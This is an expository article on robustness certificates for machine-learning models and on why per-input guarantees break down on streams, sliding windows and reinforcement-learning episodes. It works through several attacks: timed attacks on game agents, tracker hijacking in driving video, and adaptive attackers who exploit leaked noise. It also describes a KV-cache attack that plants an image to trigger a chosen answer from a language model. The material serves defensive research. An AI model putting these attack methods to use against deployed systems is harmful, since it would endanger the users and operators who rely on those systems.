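# Robustness certificates for models that read a stream of dependent inputs

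## What a robustness certificate promises and what it takes for granted

A robustness certificate is a proof that a machine-learning model's output stays the same, or that its average performance falls by no more than a known amount, when somebody alters the model's input within a stated limit. Research on certificates grew out of a weakness that Biggio and colleagues described in 2013 and Szegedy and colleagues in 2014. A network that classifies photographs well will often give a different answer after a change to the pixels too small for a viewer to notice. Researchers call the change an adversarial perturbation and the altered photograph an adversarial example. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) also lists audio perturbations that a listener cannot hear, and others that displace or collapse the boxes an object detector draws. Such perturbations are easy to compute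 but rarely occur by chance, so testing with ordinary noise does not reveal them.

The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which engineers search for adversarial examples while the model trains and add them to the training data. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the best model of this kind classifies 74% of images correctly under attack. That percentage depends on which attacks the testers tried, because a search that finds no harmful perturbation may have been too weak. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point to a series of defences that looked sound until someone built a stronger attack. A certificate covers every perturbation within its limit, including those that no known method would find.

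### What a certificate states

Let f be a classifier, x an input, and d a measure of the distance between inputs. A certificate at radius ε proves that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε. The largest ε for which the proof holds is the certified radius of x. This per-input certificate covers one prediction and assumes that the attacker changes only the current input.

A certificate's claim depends on how it measures distance. Much of the literature uses the ℓ2 distance, the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixels. An attacker with an ℓ2 limit of 1 can move a single pixel across its full range of 255 levels, 100 pixels by about 25 levels each, or 1,000 pixels by about 8 levels each. Rotating the photograph by a few degrees usually changes it by an ℓ2 distance far greater than 1, so the certificate gives no protection against such a rotation, even if it looks harmless.

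A certified prediction is stable but not necessarily correct. If a model classifies a dog as a cat with high confidence, that prediction can still have a valid certificate. The lack of a certificate is also only weak evidence that a prediction is unstable. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) explains that a certificate is sound, because a positive answer rules out any successful attack within the radius, but need not be complete, because a negative answer may only mean that the proof technique was too weak for that input.

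In use, the defender sees only the received input, which an attacker may already have altered, and so computes the certificate around that input. If the certified radius is at least as large as the attacker's limit, the clean input lies inside the certified region and would have led to the same prediction. ℓ2 distance is symmetric, so the same radius applies in both directions. Changes to text may not be symmetric. If an attacker can insert words, the defender needs a certificate that covers deleting them.

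### Bounding the output over a region

One way to obtain a certificate is to bound the network's output over the region of inputs the attacker can reach. A verifier starts from that region, for example every image whose pixels each lie within ε of the original, and works forward layer by layer. At each neuron it computes a lower and an upper bound on the values that inputs in the region could produce. The certificate holds if, at the last layer, the lower bound on the predicted class's score is above the upper bound on every other class's score.

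The limits are usually too wide because they allow combinations of neuron values that no single input could produce. Verifiers tighten them by branch and bound, which splits a problem into smaller cases and bounds each one separately. The number of cases can grow very quickly, and exact verification is NP-complete for networks built from the common ReLU unit, which passes positive values and sets negative ones to zero. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call verification an open problem. The best tools in the competition combined linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors, and one benchmark deliberately included small image classifiers that the eventual winner had failed to settle within 1,000 seconds. Eight of the thirteen tools also returned at least one wrong verdict or reported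 a counterexample without supplying it. The winner had one such result, and an unfinished tool had the most, with 955.

A bound that takes less computation uses the network's Lipschitz constant L, the most that its scores can change per unit of change in the input. If the top score leads the runner-up by a margin M, then no ℓ2 perturbation smaller than M/(√2·L) can change the prediction. Computing this radius takes a single run of the network, but L must be known, and it must be small for the radius to be useful. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network has a margin of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 image, but a perturbation of about 0.07 is enough to eliminate it. A network built to have L = 1 certifies a radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

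Networks with a built-in limit on their Lipschitz constant L were small until recently. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled the design to between one and two billion parameters on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes. Standard attention layers, the core of the transformers behind today's language models, have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those for convolutional image networks.

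These proofs assume exact arithmetic, but a certifier is a program and may not implement them faithfully. When Tobler, Syeda and Murray checked the published code of GloRo, a Lipschitz-based method, they found flaws that an attacker could exploit. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of a handwritten-digit test set at radius 1.58, while an attack found adversarial examples within that radius for an even larger share of the set.

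### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing changes how one queries a network without changing the network itself. Lecuyer and colleagues proposed it as a provable defence, and in 2019 Cohen and colleagues then proved the first tight bound for it. Later work on streams starts from their form of the bound.

Take any classifier f. Add to the input x a random vector whose coordinates each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and record the class that f returns. Do this many times with fresh noise. The smoothed classifier returns the class that comes up most often. Write p for the probability that f returns this class on a noisy copy of x. Now let an attacker shift x by a vector of ℓ2 length ε before the noise goes on. The probability of the same class is then at least

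Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹(p), is the point that has probability p below it, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. The ratio ε/σ measures the attacker's shift in units of the noise.

To prove the bound, Cohen and colleagues consider all classifiers that return the class with probability p on noisy copies of x, and find the one that returns it least often on noisy copies of the shifted point. An argument close to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on telling two distributions apart, shows that this worst-case classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. For noisy copies of x to fall on the correct side with probability p, the boundary must be at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. An attacker who moves x straight towards it by ε reduces the distance to σΦ⁻¹(p) − ε, and dividing by σ gives the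 bound. The bound also applies to real networks, which look nothing like this classifier, because no classifier with the same p can do worse.

A class with more than half the probability beats all others together, so the prediction is safe while the bound stays above 1/2. That happens for every ε below the radius

r = σΦ⁻¹(p).

If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64. If the attacker moves the input by 0.3, the probability of the class is still at least 0.75. This lower bound falls to 0.61 at a distance of 0.5, one half at 0.64, and 0.37 at 0.8. The prediction may well stay the same at 0.8, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

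Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so one estimates it by sampling and uses a cautious lower limit instead, which reduces the radius. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies receive the class, the lower limit at 99.9% confidence is about 0.87 and the radius shrinks from 0.64 to about 0.56. The certificate is then probabilistic, with a one in a thousand chance of being wrong in this example. Large radii need many samples. Even if every noisy copy receives the same class, certifying a radius of 4σ at 99.9% confidence takes about 100,000 samples. Cohen and colleagues used that many for each image, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph.

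The certificate also assumes that the system draws new noise for every query and that the attacker chooses the perturbation without knowing that noise. Zargarbashi and colleagues state this condition, but many papers leave it implicit.

### Certified accuracy

A certified radius applies to a single input, so researchers summarize a model by its certified accuracy at radius r, which is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Wrong predictions do not count, even if they are stable. Cohen and colleagues obtained the following values on ImageNet, using the best noise level for each radius.

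| ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy of the same smoothed model without attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows larger radii but lowers ordinary accuracy. More recent work has focused on how much computation sampling requires as well as on the radius. At the much smaller radius of 0.14, Zargarbashi and colleagues report 56% certified accuracy for smoothing with 2,000 runs of the network per image. They compare this with 35% for a method that needs a single run, though on a different architecture.

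Each percentage estimates the probability that a new input, drawn from the same source as the test set, meets both requirements. The estimate is good if the test inputs are independent draws. Cohen and colleagues certified a subsample of 500 ImageNet photographs, and for 500 independent draws a result of 49% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. For 500 consecutive frames from a few films, the true uncertainty would be much larger, because neighbouring frames tend to succeed or fail together. The percentage is also an average over natural inputs, so it does not indicate the error rate on inputs that an attacker picks.

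### Streams, windows, episodes and feedback

A smart speaker listening for its wake word receives sound from its microphone in short slices, say fifty a second. A sequence of inputs that arrive one after another like this is a stream. A single slice is too short to hold a word, so the detector bases each decision on the w most recent slices, called its window. At step i the window is (xᵢ₋w₊₁, …, xᵢ). With w = 50, the window spans one second of sound, and each slice is used in 50 decisions. *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window* (Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi, 2023) studies detectors of this type, along with models that recognise human activities from sensor readings.

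Once the smart speaker wakes up, it answers, and the person responds to what it said. This is feedback, because the speaker's outputs now influence its later inputs. The term also covers what an attacker learns from the outputs. For example, someone who plays doctored audio through an open window can tell from the chime which attempt worked.

An episode is one complete run of a system that acts, here from the wake word to the end of the conversation. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) certifies the total reward at the end of an episode, which is a whole game of Pong or a full attempt at balancing a pole. Individual moves may still change under attack. A wrong move has little effect while the ball is at the far side of the screen, but it can lose the point as the ball reaches the paddle.

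### Three meanings of "independent"

Papers on certificates often say they assume independent inputs. This assumption can be about the data, the model or the attacker, and a system can satisfy it in any one of these senses while violating it in the others.

Independence between data inputs means that one natural input gives no information about the next. Speech lacks this property, since a slice from the middle of a vowel is almost certain to be followed by more of the same vowel. The smoothing radius does not rely on independence between inputs, because the bound concerns one fixed x and the noise around it. It is equally valid whether x came from a shuffled archive or from the middle of a sentence. Dependence does make averages over inputs less reliable, which affects the error bar on certified accuracy and any certificate whose guarantee is itself an average. Zargarbashi and colleagues,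 for instance, replace most of the sampling with a test that needs little computation and wrongly approves at most a chosen share of inputs on average. The test requires calibration inputs that are exchangeable with the future clean input, meaning that their order carries no information, and a stream whose content drifts over the day does not meet this requirement.

Independence of predictions is a property of the model, meaning that each output uses only its own input. A classifier that labels video frames one at a time has this property even though the frames resemble one another. The wake-word detector lacks it because each slice of audio is used in w decisions, which would be true even if the slices were unrelated and arrived in random order. Kumar and colleagues, who study sliding windows, cite the assumptions of independent inputs and independent predictions together to explain why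 certificates for single inputs may not hold on a stream, but only the overlap between predictions affects the radius.

The easiest assumption to overlook is that the attacker's change at one step does not depend on noise the system drew earlier or on outputs it already gave. This holds for an oblivious attacker, who fixes every move before the system runs, but not for an adaptive attacker, who watches and responds. The Gaussian proof needs this independence because it compares two normal distributions that differ only by a shift. Suppose the system adds noise at two successive steps, and the attacker can work out the first noise value before changing the second input. If that value was positive, she raises the second input by 1; otherwise she leaves it alone. Half of the joint distribution has then shifted and half has not, so the result is no longer a shifted normal distribution, and the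 formula does not follow for the two steps together. Kumar and colleagues identified this problem in their work on policy smoothing and had to prove a new version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma to solve it.

The original bound still holds for either step on its own, provided that the noise at that step is fresh and the attacker chooses her change before the system draws the noise. A system that reuses the same noise pattern for every query to save effort loses this guarantee. Even if it classifies unrelated photographs separately, an attacker who infers the pattern from earlier answers can choose a perturbation that exploits it.

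## Writing down what the attacker can do over time

For a single input, a distance and a radius are enough to describe the attacker. On a stream, attackers of very different strength can have the same radius, because the radius doesn't specify how long a change stays in the model's memory or what the attacker learns before making the next change. Security researchers call the written description of an attacker a threat model. For a stream, it needs five entries, which the table gives for the smart speaker and an attacker who plays doctored sound through an open window.

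| Entry | What to decide | The smart speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | How many earlier items can affect an output | The last 50 slices, or one second of sound |
| Feedback | Whether outputs change later inputs | Yes, because the person responds once it wakes |
| Knowledge | What the attacker sees before each change | The sound in the room so far, and the chime |
| Finality | Whether the attacker can change an old item again | No, a sound stays the same in all 50 windows |
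| Budget | How the limit on changes adds up | A maximum change per slice |

### Memory and feedback

Changing one item can affect only one output if the model processes each item separately, and at most w outputs if it uses a window of w items. In many other systems, the effect has no fixed limit. Software that follows cars through a video updates its estimate of each car's position and speed with every frame, so the influence of an old frame fades but never quite ends. Systems that trace an object's outline through a video often keep features of the first frame for the whole sequence. *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation* (2026) presents an attack that corrupts these stored features. Earlier attacks erased the outline in the first frame, but the stored features could still contain traces of the object, which might allow the system to recover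 it later.

Removing an item from memory does not always remove its effect. A language model's KV cache stores intermediate results for everything the model has read. *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV Cache* (2026) considers an attacker who plants an altered image early in a conversation. The model later loses access to the image, but it processed some of the following text while the image was still there. The cached results for that text can carry the image's effect forward until a certain question triggers the attacker's chosen answer. For a certificate, w therefore has to count every item that contributed to any stored value, including items the system has since deleted.

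If outputs change later inputs, the attacker gains a second way to influence the system, and this influence does not count against her budget. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out the usual model. An agent, meaning a system that acts to collect reward, is in a true state sₜ. The attacker sees sₜ and shows the agent an altered version s̃ₜ. The agent chooses its action from s̃ₜ, and the next true state depends on sₜ and that action. The budget limits the distance between sₜ and s̃ₜ at each step, but it does not limit how far the attacked episode drifts from the unattacked one. In Pong, a small change to one picture can make the agent miss the ball, which changes the rest of the game even if the attacker alters no later pictures.

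This attacker alters only what the agent observes. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes this attacker from one who acts in the environment, for example by playing as the opponent. An opponent's moves change the true state, so a certificate for altered observations does not cover them.

### What the attacker sees and whether a change is final

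A certificate stays valid if the real attacker knows less than the proof assumes, so it makes sense for the proof to assume the attacker knows a lot. Kumar and colleagues, in their work on sliding windows, give the attacker all the model's weights. Kumar and colleagues, in their work on policy smoothing, let each change depend on the current observation and on all earlier states, actions and noise. As with single inputs, the attacker does not know the noise for the current step.

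Attack experiments often assume much less. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies robots that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The attacker sees only a short opening stretch of the robot's run, then designs one patch that stays in every later frame. She falls between an oblivious and an adaptive attacker, because she uses what she has seen but cannot respond to later events.

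The distinction between oblivious and adaptive attackers matters only if the attacker cannot predict the whole run. If she knows the weights and all future inputs, and neither the system nor its surroundings behave randomly, she can simulate the run beforehand, and a fixed plan works as well as reacting. Fresh noise or an unpredictable opponent gives her a reason to watch and respond.

If the model keeps learning, a description of the attacker needs to specify which version of the weights the attacker knows at each step. *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP* (2026) studies a classifier that learns from each example exactly once. The paper distinguishes attacks built against a fixed earlier copy of the model from attacks rebuilt against its current state at every step.

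Whether a change is final usually depends on where the attacker has access. If she alters the sound before it reaches the speaker's buffer, the detector uses the same altered slice in all 50 windows. If she has access between the buffer and the detector, she can supply a different version of that slice for each window, designed for that window's decision. Kumar and colleagues cover both cases for sliding windows. In their policy smoothing experiments, where some agents use the last five observations, the attacker can change each observation only once. They argue that a realistic attacker can alter observations as the agent receives them but not those already in its memory.

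### Three budgets on a stream of 100 items

Let dᵢ be the size of the change to item i in a stream of 100 items. A per-item budget of 0.1 requires dᵢ ≤ 0.1 for every item. An average budget of 0.1 requires d₁ + … + d₁₀₀ ≤ 10. A total Euclidean budget of 1 requires √(d₁² + … + d₁₀₀²) ≤ 1. All three allow a change of 0.1 to every item, but they differ when the attacker changes only a few items.

| Budget | Change to all 100 items | To 25 items | To 4 items | To 1 item |
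|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 0.1 per item | 0.1 each | 0.1 each | 0.1 each | 0.1 |
| Average of 0.1 | 0.1 each | 0.4 each | 2.5 each | 10 |
| Total Euclidean norm of 1 | 0.1 each | 0.2 each | 0.5 each | 1 |

On this stream, a certificate for the average budget also covers the other two. If each change is at most 0.1, their total norm is at most √(100 × 0.1²) = 1. Changes with a total norm of at most 1 have sizes that sum to at most √100 × 1 = 10, an average of 0.1.

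The order no longer holds when the length changes. On 10,000 items, a total norm of 1 allows a change of only 0.01 to every item, so it no longer covers an attacker who changes each item by 0.1. An average budget of 0.1 allows a change of 1,000 to a single item. In practice, the range of the data limits the size of a change. Each item in the speech experiment by Kumar and colleagues consists of 4,000 numbers between 0 and 1, so no change can exceed √4,000, or about 63. With an average budget of 0.1, an attacker could therefore replace about one item in 630 with any values in that range.

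The timing of the limit matters too. If the average only has to hold at the end of the stream, the attacker can use all 10 on the first item. If it has to hold at every moment, she can use at most 5 in total by item 50. Kumar and colleagues impose such a running limit on the attack they use to test their sliding-window certificate.

If the attacker can change an item again in each window, the average is over copies of items, with one copy for each window the item appears in. With w = 2, a stream of 100 items has 200 copies, so an average of 0.1 allows a total change of 20, which she may put entirely into one copy. Making the same change to an item in both windows uses twice as much of her budget as making it in one, so a stated budget of 0.1 is hard to interpret without the entry on finality.

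Many attack papers use a per-item budget, whereas the certificate for policy smoothing uses a total budget, so their numbers are not directly comparable. *CIVA* (2026) attacks agents that learn a predictive model of their surroundings. The attacker tries to minimize the total reward from a chosen starting point to the end of the episode, with the same pixel limit on every frame. The attacker also tries to make the changes vary smoothly from frame to frame, since flicker could reveal the attack. A certificate that ignores this smoothness restriction is still valid but may understate the agent's robustness.

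### Waiting for a critical moment

In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) tested how much an attacker gains by choosing when to attack agents playing five Atari games. At each step, the attacker compares the highest and lowest probabilities the agent assigns to its possible actions. If the difference exceeds a threshold, she alters the picture to make the agent take the least probable action. In Pong, the difference is large when the ball is about to pass the paddle. The researchers varied the threshold and recorded the agents' reward. On average, attacking 25% of the steps reduced the reward as much as attacking all of them. The attacker changed each pixel by at most 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about two of 255 brightness levels.

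Leaving some items unchanged helps an attacker under a per-item budget mainly by making the attack harder to detect. Under the other budgets, it also lets the attacker make larger changes to the remaining items. An attacker who changes only 25 of 100 items can make each change four times as large under the average budget, and twice as large under the total norm, as if it changed all 100 equally.

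Later attacks select time steps in other ways. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, describes one that predicts the damage from each possible attack and picks the most damaging one, and another that trains an adversary to find the critical moments. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) designs textures for objects in a robot's view and gives later time steps exponentially more weight, because a robot completing a task needs the most precision near the end. *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (2026) attacks video models used in driving by selecting critical frames and then altering the regions where objects move between frames.

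*Online Adversarial Attacks* (Mladenovic, Bose and colleagues, 2021) gives the attacker a fixed number of attempts, k, on a stream of n items. She must decide whether to attack each item as it arrives, and she cannot return to an item she has passed over. This is a version of the secretary problem, a puzzle about hiring the best applicants when they arrive one at a time in random order. The attacker watches the first part of the stream without acting and notes the k highest scores, where a score estimates how well an attack on that item would work. After that, she attacks any item that beats the lowest score on her list, updating the list each time, until she runs out of attempts. For k = 2 and a long stream, this rule achieves on average at least 42.7% of the value available to someone who knew the whole stream in advance.

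In the experiments, the attacker had no access to the target model or its answers, and estimated the scores by attacking a similar model of her own. The streams were test sets in random order. The table gives the share of 1,000 one-step attack attempts that succeeded.

| Target model | Random choice | Online rule | Choice with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 59.2% | 85.2% | 86.5% |
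| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 32.5% | 91.7% | 97.2% |
| Handwritten digits, adversarial training | 2.1% | 12.7% | 18.9% |

When the attacker had only ten attempts on the adversarially trained digit model, her success rate rose to 68.2%, because she could limit them to the weakest items. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training helped against an attacker who chose items at random but made the model easier to attack for one who selected them. Mladenovic and colleagues explain that a high score on the attacker's own model predicted success more reliably when the target had this training.

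The selection rule can also do worse than random choice. With a stronger attack on an ordinary digit model, it succeeded in 49.7% of 1,000 attempts, compared with 67.9% for random choice. Mladenovic and colleagues attribute this to items that scored highly on the attacker's model but did not fool the target. That does not explain why choosing by the target's own scores did no better, at 49.6%.

These target models had no memory, and the images arrived in random order, so the attacker's advantage came entirely from choosing which images to attack. A system can therefore be vulnerable to timed attacks even if it processes each item separately. The guarantee for the secretary rule depends on the random order. Consecutive frames of a film are not in random order, so an attacker who sets her threshold during a quiet scene may use up her attempts early in the next one.

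### Preparing an effect several steps ahead

Self-driving software typically detects the objects in each frame and passes them to a tracker, which links them over time. In a recommended setting for 30 frames per second, the tracker drops a car only after 60 frames without a matching detection, and accepts a new one only after 6 frames of steady detection. In *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) show that an attacker who only hides a car from the detector must therefore fool 60 frames in a row to be sure of success, which they translate into a success rate above 98%. If frames failed independently, even an attack that works on 98.3% of them would succeed on 60 in a row only about 36% of the time.

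Their own attack exploits the tracker's memory. A patch on the back of the car makes the detector miss the car's true position and report a similar box slightly to one side. The tracker matches the shifted box to the same car and estimates that the car is moving sideways. When the attack stops, the tracker's estimate can keep drifting in that direction for two seconds. The detector finds the real car again, but the tracker treats it as a new object and ignores it for another 6 frames.

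Jia and colleagues tested this on 20 clips of road traffic, hand-picked from 100 random ones. The attack needed two to three frames on average and succeeded almost every time with three. Hiding the car for that few frames worked in at most 25% of cases. A single attacked frame was enough in 30% of cases at one typical tracker setting and 50% at another, so the tracker can still be vulnerable when a certificate covers nearly every frame of a clip. The experiment altered recorded video digitally, and a printed patch on a real road may be less reliable.

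An attacker can also steer the system towards a state she chooses. In a second experiment, Lin and colleagues picked target states that an Atari game could reach within a given number of steps. Their attacker uses a model that predicts future frames from a sequence of actions. She samples 2,000 sequences, keeps the 400 that end closest to the target, and uses these to sample better ones. She then alters the current frame so that the agent takes the first action of the best sequence, and plans again after the game responds. For targets less than 40 steps away, she succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. The other two games contain several enemies that move at random, and the model predicted them less accurately. How far an attacker can steer the system therefore depends on how predictable the environment is, as well as on her budget.

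Wang and colleagues designed a patch that works over a long run without further planning. It disrupts the robot's recognition of the objects in its instructions and alters its path, so errors in perception and movement add up. They report significantly lower success rates in simulation and on real robots.

### Learning from the system's reactions

An attacker who can run the system many times can learn which moments matter instead of working them out in advance. Zhang and colleagues train an attacker by trial and error, just as the agent is trained. The attacker's action is the change to the observation, and her reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. Training requires no access to the agent's weights. For a fixed agent without memory, the optimal attacker does the most damage possible within the per-step limit. In practice a neural network only approximates this optimum, so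 the result shows that some amount of damage is possible but does not rule out a worse attack.

They tested the method on four simulated robots that earn reward by moving forward. The four-legged robot Ant collected 5,687 points on average without an attack, and 5,261 when random noise of the permitted size disturbed its sensors. The strongest earlier attack reduced this to 268, with the robot barely moving. The learned attacker lowered it to −872 by making the robot walk backwards. The two attacks differed less on the one-legged Hopper, which scored 794 under the earlier attack and 636 under the learned one.

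In this experiment, the attacker could change each of Ant's 111 sensor values by up to 0.15 at every step. The total change could therefore reach an ℓ2 norm of 1.58 in one step and 15.8 over 100 steps. A certificate for a total norm of 1 would not cover an attack of that size.

Most of the attacker's learning takes place before the episode in which she does the damage. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes this learning in its threat model. The attacker disturbs the agent's observations, records the resulting states, actions and rewards, and uses the record to improve her strategy. According to the paper, this is easy to do in the real world. That is plausible for a game that displays its score, but less so for a deployed robot, which may not compute a reward after training. A threat model should therefore state separately what the attacker can observe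 while learning and during the attacked episode.

### When memory makes the attack harder

The tracker's memory makes hijacking possible, but it also protects the tracker against an attacker who only hides objects. Memory can protect an agent too. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid containing a goal and several traps, where the attacker can shift the agent's observed position to a neighbouring square. An agent that considers only its current observed position plays perfectly without an attack, but repeatedly walks into a trap under this one. A controller with eight internal memory states avoids almost all the damage. An agent that remembers its own moves can rule out squares it could not have reached.

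The benefit is less clear for neural networks. Zhang and colleagues compared agents with and without an LSTM, a network component that carries information from one step to the next. The table gives the average reward under the strongest of six types of attack. Adversarial training here means training the agent against a learned attacker.

| Robot | Ordinary training, no memory | Ordinary training, LSTM | Adversarial training, no memory | Adversarial training, LSTM |
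|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 636 | 784 | 976 | 1,224 |
| Walker2d | 1,086 | 1,259 | 2,213 | 3,219 |
| Ant | −872 | −513 | 33 | 716 |
| HalfCheetah | −660 | −886 | 2,170 | 2,485 |

With ordinary training, the LSTM made little difference and did slightly worse on HalfCheetah. With adversarial training, it did better on all four robots, although the HalfCheetah results vary so much between episodes that the difference means little. Part of the improvement could come from weaker attacks, because the proof that a learned attacker can find the worst case applies to agents without memory. When the agent has memory, the best change at each step may depend on earlier inputs, and an attacker that uses only the current state can miss it.

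## Checking whether a certificate for single inputs holds on a stream

With a description of the attacker in hand, an engineer can compare it with what a certificate's proof takes for granted. Every certificate lets some quantities vary, holds others fixed, and may average over chance. It proves a statement of the form

for every v in V, the average over r of g(v, c, r) is at least b.

Here v is what varies, V is the region it varies in, c is everything the proof holds fixed, and r is the randomness. The function g either measures performance or equals 1 for the intended output and 0 for any other. A certificate without randomness has no average over r.

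The check is to identify v, c and r and determine which of them the attacker controls. If she can change part of c, that part belongs in v, and the proof must cover a larger region. If she can influence r, or learn it before she chooses v, the average in the proof is no longer the one that applies when the system runs.

In a smoothing certificate for the smart speaker's current slice, v is that slice, r is the noise added to it, and c includes the model's weights and the 49 earlier slices. An attacker who has been playing doctored sound for the past second has already altered those 49 slices. The proof is correct, but it covers a weaker attacker, one who alters only the current slice.

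### Changes that stay in memory

A simple detector shows how large the difference can be. It raises an alarm when the mean of its last ten readings reaches a threshold, and the mean is currently 0.1 below that threshold. The table gives the smallest changes that set off the alarm.

| Readings the attacker changes | Size of each change | Euclidean norm over the window | Sum of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
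| The current one | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| The last four | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| All ten | 0.1 | 0.32 | 1.0 |

A per-input certificate holds the nine earlier readings fixed and gives a certified radius of 1.0. If an attacker can change all ten readings, the detector tolerates a change of only 0.1 per reading, or about 0.32 in Euclidean norm across the ten.

The sum of the changes is the same in every row, so an attacker with a limit on the sum gains nothing on this one decision by spreading her changes out. But a reading that she raises by 1.0 stays in the window for ten steps, and if the clean mean remains 0.1 below the threshold, the alarm sounds at all ten. She can then keep the alarm on permanently by raising every tenth reading by 1.0, an average change of 0.1 per reading. Someone who applied the per-input radius directly to the stream would expect an average of 1.0.

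The gap grows with the length of the window. If the window holds w readings and the margin is m, an attacker who changes only the current reading must change it by w × m to set off the alarm, but one who changes every reading in the window needs to change each by only m. A detector with a window of 100 and the same margin of 0.1 has a per-input radius of 10, yet changing every reading by 0.1 still sets off its alarm. An engineer who compared the two detectors by their per-input radii would wrongly conclude that the second is ten times as robust.

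The defender can even certify a false alarm that the attacker caused. Suppose she raises every reading by 0.15. Once all ten readings in the window carry her change, the mean is 0.05 above the threshold and the alarm sounds. The defender, who sees only the received readings, computes that the current one would have to fall by more than 0.5 to silence the alarm. That is above the attacker's limit of 0.15, so the false alarm counts as certified. The computation is correct, because undoing the change to the current reading alone would leave the mean 0.035 above the threshold. For a single photograph, a radius larger than the attacker's limit ensures that the clean input lies inside the certified region. Here the clean window lies outside that region because it differs from the received one in all ten readings.

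The remedy is to treat the whole window as the input, so that V contains every combination of changes the attacker could have made to it. Some methods can do this without new mathematics. For example, a verifier that limits the change to each number separately can apply the same limit to every number in the window, which gives a certificate for a per-item budget of that size. A Euclidean radius has to be converted, because if every item may change by up to ε, the change to the window can have a norm as large as ε√w. A window radius of 1 on the smart speaker therefore covers a change of only 0.14 to each of its 50 slices. For a model that carries information forward indefinitely, V has to cover changes to every item since the stream began, and the bounds usually become looser as V grows.

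### Noise that leaks to the attacker

Enlarging the region is not enough for randomized smoothing, because the attacker may also learn something about r. Kumar and colleagues give a two-step example in their work on policy smoothing. The agent acts on its first noisy observation, and the attacker can infer something about the noise from that action before choosing her second change.

The advantage this gives her is easy to compute for a robot that passes two junctions. At each junction it reads a sensor whose true value is 0, adds normal noise with standard deviation 1, and turns right if the result is positive and left if it is negative. The robot fails if it turns the same way twice, which happens half the time without an attack. The attacker has a total Euclidean budget of 1. If she has to fix both changes in advance, her best attack moves each reading by 0.71 in the same direction, which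 raises the failure rate to 64%. If she can watch the robot, she leaves the first reading alone and then moves the second by 1 in the direction of the first turn, which raises the failure rate to 84%.

The standard proof does not work for the second attack because it needs the worst-case classifier to have a flat boundary. This boundary lies where the ratio of a noisy input's likelihoods with and without the attack reaches some cut-off. For a fixed shift, the ratio depends only on how far the noise lies along the direction of the shift, so the boundary is flat.

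When the attacker watches the first turn, the ratio depends on the second noise value multiplied by the sign of the first. A point is below the cut-off if its second value is less than some number k when the first is positive, or greater than −k when the first is negative. The boundary of this set jumps at zero, so the calculation for a flat boundary does not apply. The second reading still averages 0, but its variance has doubled and it tends to have the same sign as the first, neither of which a fixed shift could cause.

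The failure rate of 84% is also the maximum under the Gaussian formula for a budget of 1, since Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.5) + 1) ≈ 0.84. The match is expected because Kumar and colleagues' new proof recovers the same formula for adaptive attackers when the noise is Gaussian. A system that uses another noise distribution needs a separate proof.

A system's outputs can reveal information about its noise even if the system doesn't act on the world. Suppose the smart speaker adds noise to each slice once, on arrival, and keeps the noisy version for all 50 windows. Each chime, or its absence, then reveals something about noise that later decisions will reuse. If the speaker instead stores the original slices and draws fresh noise for the whole window at every decision, earlier outputs give no information about the new noise. The standard proof then applies to each decision on its own, with the whole window as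 the input. The agents in the policy smoothing experiments reuse each noisy frame for several decisions, which is safe only because the new proof allows for it.

### From certified steps to certified episodes

Researchers first tried to certify agents by applying the methods for photographs to each step of an episode. The agents in this work mostly use Q-learning. A network estimates Q(s, a) for every action a in state s, where Q(s, a) is the total future reward if the agent takes that action now and plays well afterwards. Later rewards usually count for less. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

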